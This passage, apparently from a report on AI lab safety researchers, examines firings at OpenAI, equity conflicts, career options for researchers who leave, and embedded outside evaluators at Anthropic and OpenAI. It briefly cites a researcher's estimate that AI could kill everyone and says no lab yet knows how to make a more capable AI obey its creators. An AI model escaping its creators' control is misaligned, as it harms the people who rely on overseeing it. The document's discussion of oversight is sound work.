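OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also sent its staff a memo about the dispute. Outsiders can't check either account. But the three researchers' fear that their colleagues will now speak less freely is reasonable whichever account is right, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

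Researchers at the labs also have considerable power over their employers, because the best of them are scarce. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. A company spokesperson instead attributed the shift to OpenAI's experience with its own technology.

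The criticism of the political group is the best evidence that employees can speak freely, because the researchers were opposing something the leadership was doing. Hubinger's public statements are weaker evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who was not on a safety team, resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who started the team where Treutlein works, backed him up while still employed at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey its creators.

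Few companies would tolerate a statement like that from a manager, but Hubinger was not contradicting his employer about the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had joined more than 1,000 people in the industry in calling for a coordinated slowdown.

The most influential researchers are also among the best paid in the world. According to Curi, the top pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who left a doctorate in the third year to join a safety team is easier to replace, and has more reason to sign a letter with a thousand others than to write one alone.

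Doctoral students can criticise any AI company, or their university, without asking permission. Criticising their adviser is risky because they will need a letter of recommendation. But a student who hopes to work at Anthropic may already hesitate to criticise it.

### Owning shares in the company

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before starting, he publicly set out the arguments about whether he should own shares in the company. Shareholders who can influence a choice between safety and commercial success will lose money if they choose safety, and they could lose a great deal if the decision is as large as dropping out of the AI race. This might bias their judgement. Even those who saw the facts clearly might put the value of their shares ahead of everyone else's interests.

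He decided to accept the equity for the time being and to keep reconsidering, partly because he could give much of the money away. He said openly that he also wanted security for himself and his family. He pointed out that refusing shares would not remove every financial pressure, since an employee with only a salary may still avoid annoying people to keep it.

Others at Anthropic say that their shares barely affect them, and that they don't think about the share price when they argue internally for something costly. Critics reply that people often don't notice what influences them. Shares may influence some people and not others, and a reader of a lab's safety paper can't tell whether they influenced the people who wrote it.

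Suppose an employee received $800,000 in shares over four years and has worked for two. Half of the shares are vested, meaning the employee owns them outright, and the other half depend on staying. If a safety finding delayed a release and cut the share price by 5 percent, the employee would lose $40,000 on the whole grant, about six weeks' pay at a salary of $350,000. Quitting in protest would forfeit $400,000. A grant of this size therefore probably gives the employee a fairly weak reason to hide a bad result and a strong reason not to resign over one. If the share price had risen tenfold since the grant, the losses would be $400,000 and $4 million, and hiding a result would become more tempting too.

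One remedy would be to pay safety staff entirely in cash. But if the cash were worth less than the shares, some good researchers would choose the teams that build the models instead, which is why Carlsmith was unsure what the general rule should be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, Anthropic safety researchers who own its shares are not independent evaluators of its models.

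A student's stipend doesn't depend on any company's share price. A fellowship from a funder worried about AI risk may give a student a mild incentive to find such risk, but the sums are far smaller and the money usually isn't tied to a particular result.

### Is it harder to quit without a doctorate?

Employees who can easily find other work have less reason to keep quiet. Leavers have fewer other jobs open to them, because universities seldom hire professors without doctorates. Tenured professors are also in the best position to criticise the labs, because they would keep their salaries even if they offended every lab.

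Carlini's options when he left DeepMind suggest that students who leave without a doctorate may lose the chance of a faculty post. He could join Anthropic, start a security non-profit with funders who were already interested, or apply for a faculty post. A leaver with the same reputation would still have had the first two options. Carlini considered the faculty post only briefly and chose Anthropic, partly because he could leave after two months if it went badly, whereas a university or non-profit would have needed him to stay for years. He also called it a huge privilege to be able to walk away from a good job over a disagreement about publishing.

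Burns has also moved easily between employers, from OpenAI to Anthropic and then briefly to CAISI, with no known doctorate. He reportedly lost the CAISI post because he had worked at a lab, not because he lacked a degree.

Ziegler, who left Stanford for OpenAI, was later the first author of a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He then co-wrote Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents". Lawrence Chan joined METR while CHAI still listed him as a doctoral student. Non-profits that study the labs evidently hire people without a doctorate, and they are the natural employers for a leaver who wants to criticise a former company. These non-profits usually pay less than the labs and have fewer jobs.

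A leaver who wants to evaluate a former employer would first have to sell or give away any shares in it, and shareholders in a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for the outsiders who assess the company's models. Such rules are sensible, but they mean that someone can't always go straight from a lab to checking its work.

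Visas probably restrict some leavers more than the missing degree does. An employee on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That is a strong reason not to resign on principle or risk dismissal.

Lacking a doctorate seems to make it only modestly harder for an American leaver with good papers to quit a lab, as long as several labs and non-profits are hiring. The doctorate would matter more if the non-profits lost their funding or the labs all adopted the same restrictive rules, because a university would then be the main alternative. A doctoral student who falls out with an adviser in the fourth year may have fewer choices than any of these leavers, because the student has to persuade another professor in the same department to take over or give up the degree.

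### Outside evaluators at the labs

If employees can't always publish what they know, outsiders with similar access might be able to. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

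OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, the non-profit run by Burns's former adviser Jacob Steinhardt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that OpenAI decides on any request for more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which differ from Transluce's in what the evaluators may publish.

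| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can remove | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms | No veto over publication | Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
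| May the evaluators discuss removals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Under Transluce's last restriction, the public will not learn what Transluce finds about OpenAI's most capable models if OpenAI keeps them for internal use. The complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them.

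Critics have focused on whether evaluators can talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A safety researcher who has read Korbak's account of his dismissal might still hesitate to contact an evaluator first.

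METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under this kind of access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, although in October it had described only narrow categories. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

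METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who believed the same could have argued it internally, but would have needed permission to publish the evidence.

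The evaluators need to be independent too, and it isn't settled who should pay them. Transluce is accepting computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot, but no other funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

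Evaluators also need time and influence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot falls far short of that, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller one in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

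These arrangements do not include a review of individual researchers' papers, but they could still help a leaver whose results the company would rather not publish. A manager has less reason to withhold a result if METR might find it in the same records and report that something was missing. This works only if outsiders can learn enough from such a report to ask further questions.

On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers. She accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.
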